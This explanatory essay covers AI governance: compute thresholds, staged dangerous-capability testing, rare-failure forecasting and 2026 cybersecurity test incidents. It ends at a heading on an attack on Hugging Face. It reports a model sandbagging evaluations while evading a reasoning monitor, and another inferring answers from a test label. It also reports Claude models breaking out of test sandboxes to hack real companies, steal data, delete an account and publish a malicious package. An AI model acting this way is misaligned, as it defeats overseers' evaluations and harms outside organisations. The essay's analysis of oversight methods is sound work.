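Reasoning training is the main example. After pre-training, a developer gives the model problems with checkable answers and rewards it for solving them, and the model learns to work through a problem at length before answering. This training raised R1-Zero's score from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, 29 points higher than GPT-4o's 48%. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o with less than 10% extra compute. On the earlier trend of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, 10% more compute would have added about half a point.

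Distillation is another way to make a model more capable with little counted compute. A small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", and the rules usually count only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute. Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and in late 2024 Flash scored about 49% on GPQA Diamond and Pro about 58%. In its notes, Epoch AI treats Flash's compute as implicitly including Pro's. A compute threshold would flag either every small model distilled from a large one or none of them, depending on whether the regulator counts the teacher's compute.

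Developers also use models to write training data and to grade a new model's answers. For Microsoft's phi-4, writing the data took about a quarter of the pre-training budget. The part of the AI Act that contains *Recital 111* (AI Act Service Desk) includes synthetic data and fine-tuning in total training compute, whereas President Biden's order left out synthetic data. According to Epoch AI, neither approach accounts for grading models, although OpenAI's researchers gave such models much of the credit for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

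A rule that counts training compute cannot measure what happens after training. A model can get more answers right by thinking for longer, by trying many times and choosing the best attempt, or by using tools such as a web browser or a place to run code. Ansari suggests that a capability that would normally need 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the user spent enough compute on running the model. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to stay below a threshold: spending more compute on running the model, fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an existing model. Only the first needs no further training.

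Supporters of compute thresholds have changed their position in response. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. R1-Zero's extra 20% was unusual by that standard. A year later, Heim was one of four contributors to a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*. It recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model, with specific exceptions. It also acknowledges that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened.

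Counting more kinds of compute would fix part of the problem. If reasoning training grows to take most of the budget, a total that includes it will also rise, and the model will cross the threshold. But a plain sum weights every operation equally, and the o1 example suggests that an operation spent on reasoning can be worth many times one spent on pre-training. Effective compute, which Anthropic has used as a trigger in its safety policy, is meant to account for this by converting efficiency gains into an equivalent amount of extra compute. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure.

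A stronger reply is that new capabilities still tend to appear first in the most expensive models. Even a distilled model learns from a teacher model that someone had to train first. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that examining the largest models gives society time to prepare before smaller ones catch up. Epoch AI, despite its criticisms, agrees that frontier capabilities are likely to keep arising at the top of the compute range. The benefit depends on how long smaller models take to catch up and whether anyone uses that time to prepare. It is also smaller if a model's weights are public, since anyone can then fine-tune the model or distil from it without repeating the expensive training.

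Longer reasoning also costs money on every use, so a poor attacker may not be able to afford the extra capability. This is little protection against a government, or against an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

### Which way should the line move?

Most people who discuss the EU's compute threshold think it is out of date, but they disagree about whether to raise or lower it. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Regnier noted that many models were probably above the threshold already, which is a reason to raise it, and that DeepSeek had reached the frontier with less compute than the threshold, which is a reason to lower it.

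The disagreement comes from two possible aims. A regulator may want to find the most advanced models of the day. The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, so a threshold set at 10²⁵ in 2023 would have to rise 64-fold in three years, to 6.4 × 10²⁶, to keep pace. Alternatively, a regulator may want to find every model that can do a particular dangerous thing. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, so the threshold for this aim would have to fall 16-fold over the same three years, to about 6 × 10²³.

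After only three years, the two aims require cut-offs that differ by a factor of a thousand, so no single cut-off can serve both. A compromise would miss capable small models and still flag large ones that are no longer remarkable.

The number of models above a fixed threshold also keeps growing. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by June 2025, and Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens more would probably cross it within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 forecast by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, gives a 90% range of 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. Raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ would therefore reduce the number of models above it at first, but that number would grow large again within a few years. These counts rely on outside estimates for companies that don't publish their compute.

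### Thresholds tied to the frontier

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of capability. The compute threshold would therefore rise as the frontier moves. Kumar and Manning calculated that a similar rule, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This approach fits the finding by Mertens and colleagues that compute explains performance best at the frontier.

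Setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would make the number of full assessments predictable, but it has drawbacks. Suppose the largest run so far took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which puts the threshold at 5 × 10²⁵. If one company then trains a model with 5 × 10²⁷, the threshold rises to 5 × 10²⁶, and some models that were covered a week earlier are now exempt, even though they are no safer. Covering the 15 models trained with the most compute avoids the jump, but then a company can't tell whether its model is covered unless it knows how much compute its competitors used.

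A relative threshold also does not serve the second aim at all. A model that is dangerous today because it can help an amateur make a weapon will be just as dangerous in three years, when hundreds of better models exist, unless defences have improved. Heim and Koessler list society's ability to cope with attacks among the factors that should affect the cut-off.

### Benchmarks and user numbers

Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, and with user numbers to catch the most widely used ones.

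A regulator also has to decide how to combine the measures. A screen that flags models with either high compute or a high test score catches R1. A screen that requires both flags fewer models but still misses R1. France and Germany's wish to relieve local firms is a reason to require both, and the worry about DeepSeek is a reason to accept either.

Both additions are harder to measure than training compute. A developer knows its compute budget before training starts, but it can test the model only after training and count users only after release. Heim and Koessler therefore keep compute as the first filter. The Commission could add the other measures after release, mainly to catch models the filter had missed. According to LexisNexis, however, the Commission gave work on its systemic-risk criteria a low priority in 2026.

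### Rules for companies

Epoch AI also suggests regulating organisations. A law could apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount on developing AI, and cover everything the company does. Regulators would no longer have to decide whether a distilled model includes its teacher's compute, or whether an updated model is a new one.

A company-level rule could cover models that the company has not released. A legal commentary published by the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), argues that the EU's duties apply to models placed on the market, so a dangerous model still in testing may escape them. But Ansari cites a legal analysis that finds only narrow exceptions for AI that companies use internally. This disagreement would matter little under a company-level rule.

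California's SB 53 already combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Requiring both conditions protects small firms but makes the screen less sensitive. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could train a model far above the compute threshold and avoid the heavier duties, and DeepSeek's R1 would have fallen below that threshold whatever the company earned.

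A spending test would be better than a revenue test at finding companies that are building powerful models but not yet selling much. It would still miss a small team that fine-tunes somebody else's downloadable model for harmful purposes, because another company has already paid for the expensive training.

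## Can quick capability tests rule out danger?

Training compute is only an indirect guide to what a model can do, so frontier developers also test for dangerous capabilities directly. A thorough round of tests can take a month and needs scarce specialists, and a developer may release several models a year. Most developers therefore run quick automated tests first and save the thorough ones for models that score high or differ a lot from earlier models. This screen worked well as long as models failed the quick tests, but by 2026 the leading models were passing many of them.

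### How developers stage their tests

The most explicit screen was in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of the company's voluntary safety rules. Anthropic gave a model a comprehensive assessment only if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for efficiency gains) had risen fourfold, judging by automated tests in risky fields.
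- Six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had built up. Anthropic counted these in calendar time because it had no better way to measure them.

The executive in charge of the policy could also order an assessment, but otherwise the model needed no further testing. Each new model was compared with the last one Anthropic had fully assessed, so a series of small steps would eventually trigger a new assessment. For example, three releases that each raised effective compute by 60% over the one before would together pass the fourfold threshold.

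In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic's staff had to work out how someone could misuse the model, find strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills, and forecast how far its scores might rise before the next round of testing. They also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get dangerous help from it. They tested versions without safety training, since an attacker might get around the safeguards or steal the model. If staff could not show that the model was far enough below a capability threshold, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed" it.

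Anthropic replaced these rules in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has no fourfold rule. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, but the policy doesn't set a numerical threshold for "significantly".

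OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires automated "scalable evaluations" for every model it covers, including each frontier model OpenAI plans to release. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance to signal that the model may have reached a dangerous level. If no score crosses its threshold, the internal committee that reads the results may clear the model without further work. If the committee wants more evidence, it can ask for "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts, tests by outside organisations or laboratory studies.

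OpenAI's framework has two danger levels. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

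Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, staff first check whether the model's capabilities have changed materially, based on information such as its size and scores on general benchmarks. They may also run light versions of the company's "early warning evaluations" to confirm that the model is still below the danger level. The full evaluations have alert thresholds, which should be triggered early enough that a model doesn't reach the danger level before its next assessment. After an alert, staff may decide that the model is still far from dangerous and change the threshold. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether such a change was an honest correction. A review of the framework, *Google DeepMind’s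 Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls it an improvement that still relies on internal judgement "with limited external accountability".

The EU also has a lighter process for models that resemble earlier ones. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety commitments that developers can sign. Signatories must normally have independent evaluators test their models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can skip this step if it uses benchmark scores and features such as architecture to show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that companies don't have to publish summaries of their safety reports for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

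Comparing a new model with an old one saves a lot of work, but if the first assessment missed a danger, the company will repeat that mistake with every later model it clears for resembling the first. Benchmark scores can also stay the same while a model's behaviour changes, as happened with OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

### Why a failed test is more informative than a passed one

A quick test can rule a danger out if it measures a skill that the danger requires. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about growing viruses can't coach a beginner through making a biological weapon. Answering them all doesn't prove that a model could help, because the beginner also needs materials, practice and luck.

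Anthropic's 2025 policy applied this reasoning to AI research. One of its capability thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. That is hard to test, so Anthropic first checked whether a model could complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If the model couldn't, the company treated it as below the threshold. Otherwise, Anthropic would start testing for the threshold itself.

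How much a result proves depends on how many harmless models pass. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous and 98% of the dangerous ones pass an easy test. The table shows the chance that a model is dangerous if it passes and if it fails, first when few harmless models pass and then when nearly all do.

| Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
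| 20% | 0.3% | 35% |
| 95% | 4.3% | 10.3% |

In the first row, a fail is strong evidence of safety and a pass is a good reason to look closer. In the second row, nearly every model passes, so a pass barely changes the original 10%. Evaluators call the test saturated because, although it is no easier, it no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

All of this assumes that testers bring out what the model can do. If poor elicitation made half of the dangerous models fail, the 0.3% in the first row would become 6.5%. A model that solves a problem in 20% of its attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. A tester who allows only one attempt may therefore badly underestimate what a patient attacker could get from it.

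In an October 2024 entry in its policy log, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model's capabilities was low. It also extended the interval between assessments from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation. Doing full assessments more often can therefore make each one worse.

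Safety training can hide a capability too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to make biological weapons. Astra scored 63%, well below the 80% threshold, which would have cleared it on this test. But it had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%, enough to flag the model. The higher score is an upper bound, since Astra might have got some of those questions wrong, but a developer needs to use the upper bound when trying to rule out a capability.

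Models can also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do worse on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, an automated monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment doesn't show that it sandbags in ordinary tests. It does show that a low score is weaker evidence of low capability than it used to be, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag.

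A very low score can also point to a problem with the test. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to find the one protein out of five that binds to a target, without being told that there was only one. A random pick of one protein would be right about 20% of the time, but Astra scored 0%, and so did a version with no tendency to refuse. Astra may have named several proteins each time, in which case the score is weak evidence of how much biology it knows. The test could also produce scores that were too high. Some unfinished versions of the model worked out that there was only one correct answer because a label in the test software included "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test.

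Attackers may work harder than testers to draw out a model's capabilities. Google DeepMind treats AI research as an exception because it doesn't expect any outsider to try harder than its own staff to speed up AI research with its models. For that risk, it can look at how much the models are helping its own researchers. No company has equivalent evidence for biological weapons.

### When models began to pass

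In a February post explaining its new policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run "quickly and easily", so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a model was low. But passing them wasn't a strong argument that the risk was high either, a situation Anthropic called the "zone of ambiguity".

OpenAI uses four quick tests to judge whether a model could help a beginner create a known biological threat. It sets most of the thresholds at about the score that only one in five experts exceeds.

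| Test | Questions | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 322 | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 48% | 63% | 36% |

Astra crossed three of the four thresholds. OpenAI said that two of those three tests may be saturated and that it was treating the model as High as a precaution.

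The test that Astra failed shows a limit of ruling out danger by testing for necessary skills. If a model had to find at least 54% of the errors in published protocols to help a beginner, Astra's 45% would be enough to rule out danger, whatever its other scores. OpenAI was right not to reason this way. The threshold marks how well a strong expert does, not the minimum a helper needs to know, and a model that finds nearly half of the errors could still be useful to someone who would find none.

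One response to saturation is to write harder tests. OpenAI retired two older tests for the Critical level, which includes helping an expert develop a new and highly dangerous biological threat, and now uses four, three of them new. Astra did not cross the threshold on any of them. In one test, it had to predict how small changes to a human protein affect the protein's activity, using unpublished laboratory data. Its best score was 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. OpenAI concluded that Astra was not at the Critical level in biology.

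Developers can use harder tests that models still fail, but these tests are less closely related to the harm. Nobody knows what score on a protein puzzle would show that a model could help design a pathogen. OpenAI based its thresholds for the new tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, but it called them difficult to set and expects to change them. Failing such a test is reassuring only if a dangerous model would need the skill being tested, and some routes to a new pathogen may not require it.

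Outside tests also had mixed results. Astra got the highest score yet recorded by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, on one virology test, but it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on another biology test (61.6% against 67.6%). On tasks that required an agent to reproduce published biological AI models, a version of Astra without refusals reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69%. These results show progress in some skills, but they don't show whether Astra brings a beginner closer to making a weapon.

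Tests outside biology have saturated too. OpenAI retired the hacking tests it had used for the High level because recent models had mastered them. Anthropic had a similar problem with AI research. In February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It didn't want to rely on those assessments alone, so it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

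### Laboratory trials

An uplift trial is the most direct way to find out whether a model helps beginners. Researchers randomly divide people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group can use an AI model and the other only ordinary sources, and both attempt harmless laboratory tasks that require skills similar to those needed for dangerous ones. The difference in success rates is the uplift. These trials test hands-on skill and troubleshooting, which written questions can't measure and which OpenAI believes are among the main obstacles for a beginner.

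Anthropic supported an "extensive" trial of this kind and described the results as ambiguous in a February 2026 post. The post doesn't give the number of participants or their success rates, so readers can't tell whether the model had little effect or the trial was too small to detect one.

The second possibility is serious because difficult laboratory work has a low success rate. Suppose 5% of beginners succeed without a model and 10% with one. Doubling the number of people who can do something dangerous would matter a great deal, but researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. With 75 in each group, they would expect about four successes without the model and seven or eight with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the success rates were 20% and 40%, about 80 people in each group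 would be enough. Researchers can raise the success rate by choosing easier tasks, but then the result is less informative about the hard ones.

The other difficulty is that such studies take time, and Anthropic said that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. OpenAI released its first model with High hacking ability in February 2026 and its first with Critical ability in September. A seven-month trial that started with the first model would have finished just as the second came out.

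A positive result from a laboratory trial can still be useful when it arrives late. If an old model clearly helped beginners, a newer and more capable one probably would too, unless its safeguards were better. A finding of no uplift goes out of date much faster, because the next model may have the ability that the last one lacked. Laboratory trials are therefore better at confirming danger than at ruling it out in new models, and quick biology tests can no longer rule it out.

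### The Astra decision

The clearest public case of a company acting before it was sure is OpenAI's response to the hacking abilities of Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI tested Astra for several days in early August 2026 and concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

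A model is at the Critical level for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also at that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The tests of early August showed that Astra was capable enough for OpenAI to stop assuming it was below this level, but they didn't prove that it had reached it.

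OpenAI then treated the model as if it might be Critical. It isolated test environments more strictly, restricted access to networks and tools, and added protection for the model's weights. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. Automated monitors began checking the model's reasoning and actions whenever it acted as an agent, including during training. The company also said it would ask government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

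OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes some of the delays and expense. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run and many smaller jobs were still on hold. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered, though the figure varied widely. If the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were supposed to stop the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

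Astra was not the only cause of the delay and extra work. The two-week pause followed a separate incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI would probably have strengthened its security anyway. The posts don't show how much of the delay and work came from the precaution and how much from the response to the incident.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. An automated test of 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used engine for running web code, had not been enough to settle whether it did. Astra got a perfect score, even at the lowest reasoning setting, but its training data probably included some of the flaws. On one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead.

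OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, which provided the kind of evidence that a perfect score on the first test could not. Astra built one attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control.

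OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, after strengthening its safeguards. In tests with prompts designed to get around safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters and account checks were meant to stop some of the rest. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

The early alarm was correct. If OpenAI had waited for proof before acting, its staff would have used a Critical model for another 25 days under weaker controls. The staged approach worked as its supporters hope, since quick tests raised the alarm within days and slower ones confirmed it within weeks. But a single case can't show how often the same rule would stop work on a model that later proves harmless.

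It is less clear that OpenAI kept to its own framework. Under the 2025 text, when a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some work and continued the rest under stricter controls. That was enough only if the controls it announced on 7 August met that standard. OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but on 18 August, eleven days after the first warning, it was still describing the revision as a future task.

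### The cost of assuming the worst

Anthropic and OpenAI have both acted as if a danger is present when they can't rule it out. Anthropic wrote this rule into its 2025 policy, and OpenAI applied it to Astra in biology and hacking. The rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does. It also suits the quick tests, which were always better at ruling out a danger than at proving that one exists.

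The break-even formula for full assessments can also be used to check whether the rule is worth its cost. Suppose the loss is $200 billion, which OpenAI would count as severe, and the precautions prevent half of it. If they cost $500 million, they are worthwhile when the probability of the loss is above 0.5%. If they cost $10 billion, it has to be above 10%. "We cannot rule it out" could describe a probability of 0.1% or 30%, so the rule can be right when precautions are cheap but still lead to overspending when they are expensive.

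Anthropic put its stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons into use in May 2025, and later said that the cost to the company had been reasonable. The next levels of safeguards may be harder to reach. Anthropic cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A company that followed the rule strictly would have to stop developing its best models once it could no longer rule out the corresponding danger, even if its competitors continued. Anthropic feared that the least careful developers would then set the pace of AI development.

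OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the other company. The exception is understandable, but it makes the rule weakest when several companies are close to the same danger.

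False alarms also harm users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. Delaying defenders can make attacks easier, which is an unusual drawback for a safety measure. Giving selected defenders wider access reduces the problem, but someone has to decide whom to trust.

Under this rule, once every new frontier model passes the quick tests, they all count as dangerous, and the tests no longer help anyone decide which models to examine more closely. Anthropic found that this also weakened its case to other companies and governments. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade them to act, but a company is much less persuasive when it says it isn't sure whether the model crossed the threshold.

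Companies can often reuse safeguards, which answers part of this objection, because most of the expense comes with the first model that needs them. OpenAI expects that most releases will need few new ones. The rule is also less of a burden if a company treats it as temporary, as OpenAI did when it used the weeks after its warning to find out whether Astra was Critical. In biology the uncertainty has lasted much longer, because the tests that could resolve it take longer than the time between new models.

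### From thresholds to risk reports

Anthropic responded to the ambiguity by relying less on thresholds. It had already started in October 2024, when it dropped tests fixed in advance and began to require an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or signal danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The 2026 policy still lists capability thresholds, but its risk reports must cover much more than whether a model has crossed one.

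A risk report sets out how a model could cause a catastrophe, what it can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. It must also explain why the benefits justify that risk. For biology, the report could combine the quick tests the model passed, the ambiguous laboratory trial and the record of attempts to get past the company's filters. None of these is conclusive alone. Together they may support a rough estimate of the risk, whereas a threshold requires a yes-or-no answer from the same evidence.

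However, a company can construct an argument for the conclusion that suits it. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve each report. Outside review is required only if the report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their criticisms.

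*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that the reports improve transparency but still rely largely on the company's own account. It warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. On balance, though, it concludes that honesty about what a company can do is better than promises the company won't keep.

A duty to describe the remaining risk, however, gives a company less reason to finish its safeguards than a promise not to train a more capable model without them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, says that one of their original goals was to make developers work urgently on safeguards.

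Fixed rules are also easier to check. Under its first policy, Anthropic had to test its models every three months, and in 2024 it reported finishing one round three days late. The new policy still sets dates for the regular reports. But if the company releases a much stronger model between reports without a separate analysis, outsiders can't show that it broke a rule, because Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly more capable".

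## Which rare and severe failures do quick and full assessments miss?

People send a popular model far more prompts than its developer can test. A model that passes 1,000 test prompts without a failure may, by the rule of three, still fail on up to 0.3% of prompts. At 10 million prompts a day, that would be up to 30,000 daily failures. To lower that limit to one a day, testers would need about 30 million prompts without a failure, as many as users send in three days. A developer can learn about ordinary mistakes from users' complaints, but that is too late for failures so severe that even one is unacceptable.

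### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to predict rare failures from a small test. The method uses the fact that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A model may refuse to explain how to make chlorine gas thousands of times and then comply once. Testers who ask once learn only that it refused. If they estimate the probability that it complies, they can see how close each prompt came to getting a harmful answer.

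The method has five steps:

1. Draw test prompts at random from the kind of prompts people will send.
2. For each prompt, estimate p, the probability that the answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can sample many answers or, more cheaply, calculate how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful sentence.
3. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of its rarity. The top score among 1,000 prompts has a rarity of one in 1,000.
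5. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in real use, and turn the score back into a probability.

The line in step 4 is

ψ(n) = c + d × ln n

where ψ(n) is the score that one prompt in n reaches, and c and d are the constants that best fit the ten points. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, such values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution.

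An example with invented numbers shows how fast the risk can grow. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent by a third of its current size.

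| Prompts | Chance that the worst prompt produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1 in 15 |
| 10 million (forecast) | 1 in 6 |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failure, but 10 million prompts would probably include one that causes a failure about one time in six.

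Many tiny risks can also add up. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried the method on the company's models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 prompts meant to extract instructions. They used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

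The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Most of these misses involved tiny probabilities, where even an error by a large factor makes little practical difference. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical prompts instead of the worst ones. This is an advantage because underestimating the risk gives a developer false confidence.

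They also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points when none of the tested instructions had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. This was a modest improvement on the simpler method, which had an error of 18 points in those cases.

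The largest simulated deployment had 500,000 prompts, whereas popular models receive billions a day. A forecast for a billion prompts would have to extend the line much further while still relying on only ten points. The method also depends on the test prompts resembling those in real use. A developer can draw them from past conversations or a small trial release, but attackers try new approaches when old ones fail, and users find new uses as models improve. Someone must also define the unwanted behaviour before measuring its probability.

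### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Several incidents in 2026 involved conditions that nobody had thought to test. None was a catastrophe, but AI models broke into real organisations' systems, and some of the break-ins went unnoticed for months.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which Claude models broke into three organisations. The company later found a seventh run, from January 2026, that involved another victim. In each run, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a target machine to find hidden information. Anthropic told the model in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the exercises, knew about it.

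Anthropic gives these accounts of the four incidents:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and attacked it in four separate runs. In one of them it downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it in under an hour. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security firms checking new packages, but one leaked credentials that the model used to enter the firm's database.
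- An internal research model broke into one company's system and stopped when it realised that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up. The command for stopping didn't work, so it carried on, broke into an outside system and read someone's personal information.

The break-ins were side effects of a thorough assessment of the models. Anthropic had also audited its released models' behaviour, and it says the audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Its testers had never used an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no solution within its limits.

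Meta has said that its models also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports the same kind of failure at Google.

Asking "Can it reach the internet?" on a screening form would not have prevented the incidents in Anthropic's exercises. Everyone believed the answer was "no" and would have written that, so someone had to check. In the Opus 4.7 case, the test machine had a direct connection, and a tester could have discovered it within minutes by trying to open an outside web page. Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during the exercise, and a tester would have had to follow every path out of the environment to discover that route.

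A correct "yes" to the screening question may not be enough either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so the question would have flagged the test. But that would have helped only if the answer had led somebody to limit what the model could do online.

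### The attack on Hugging Face

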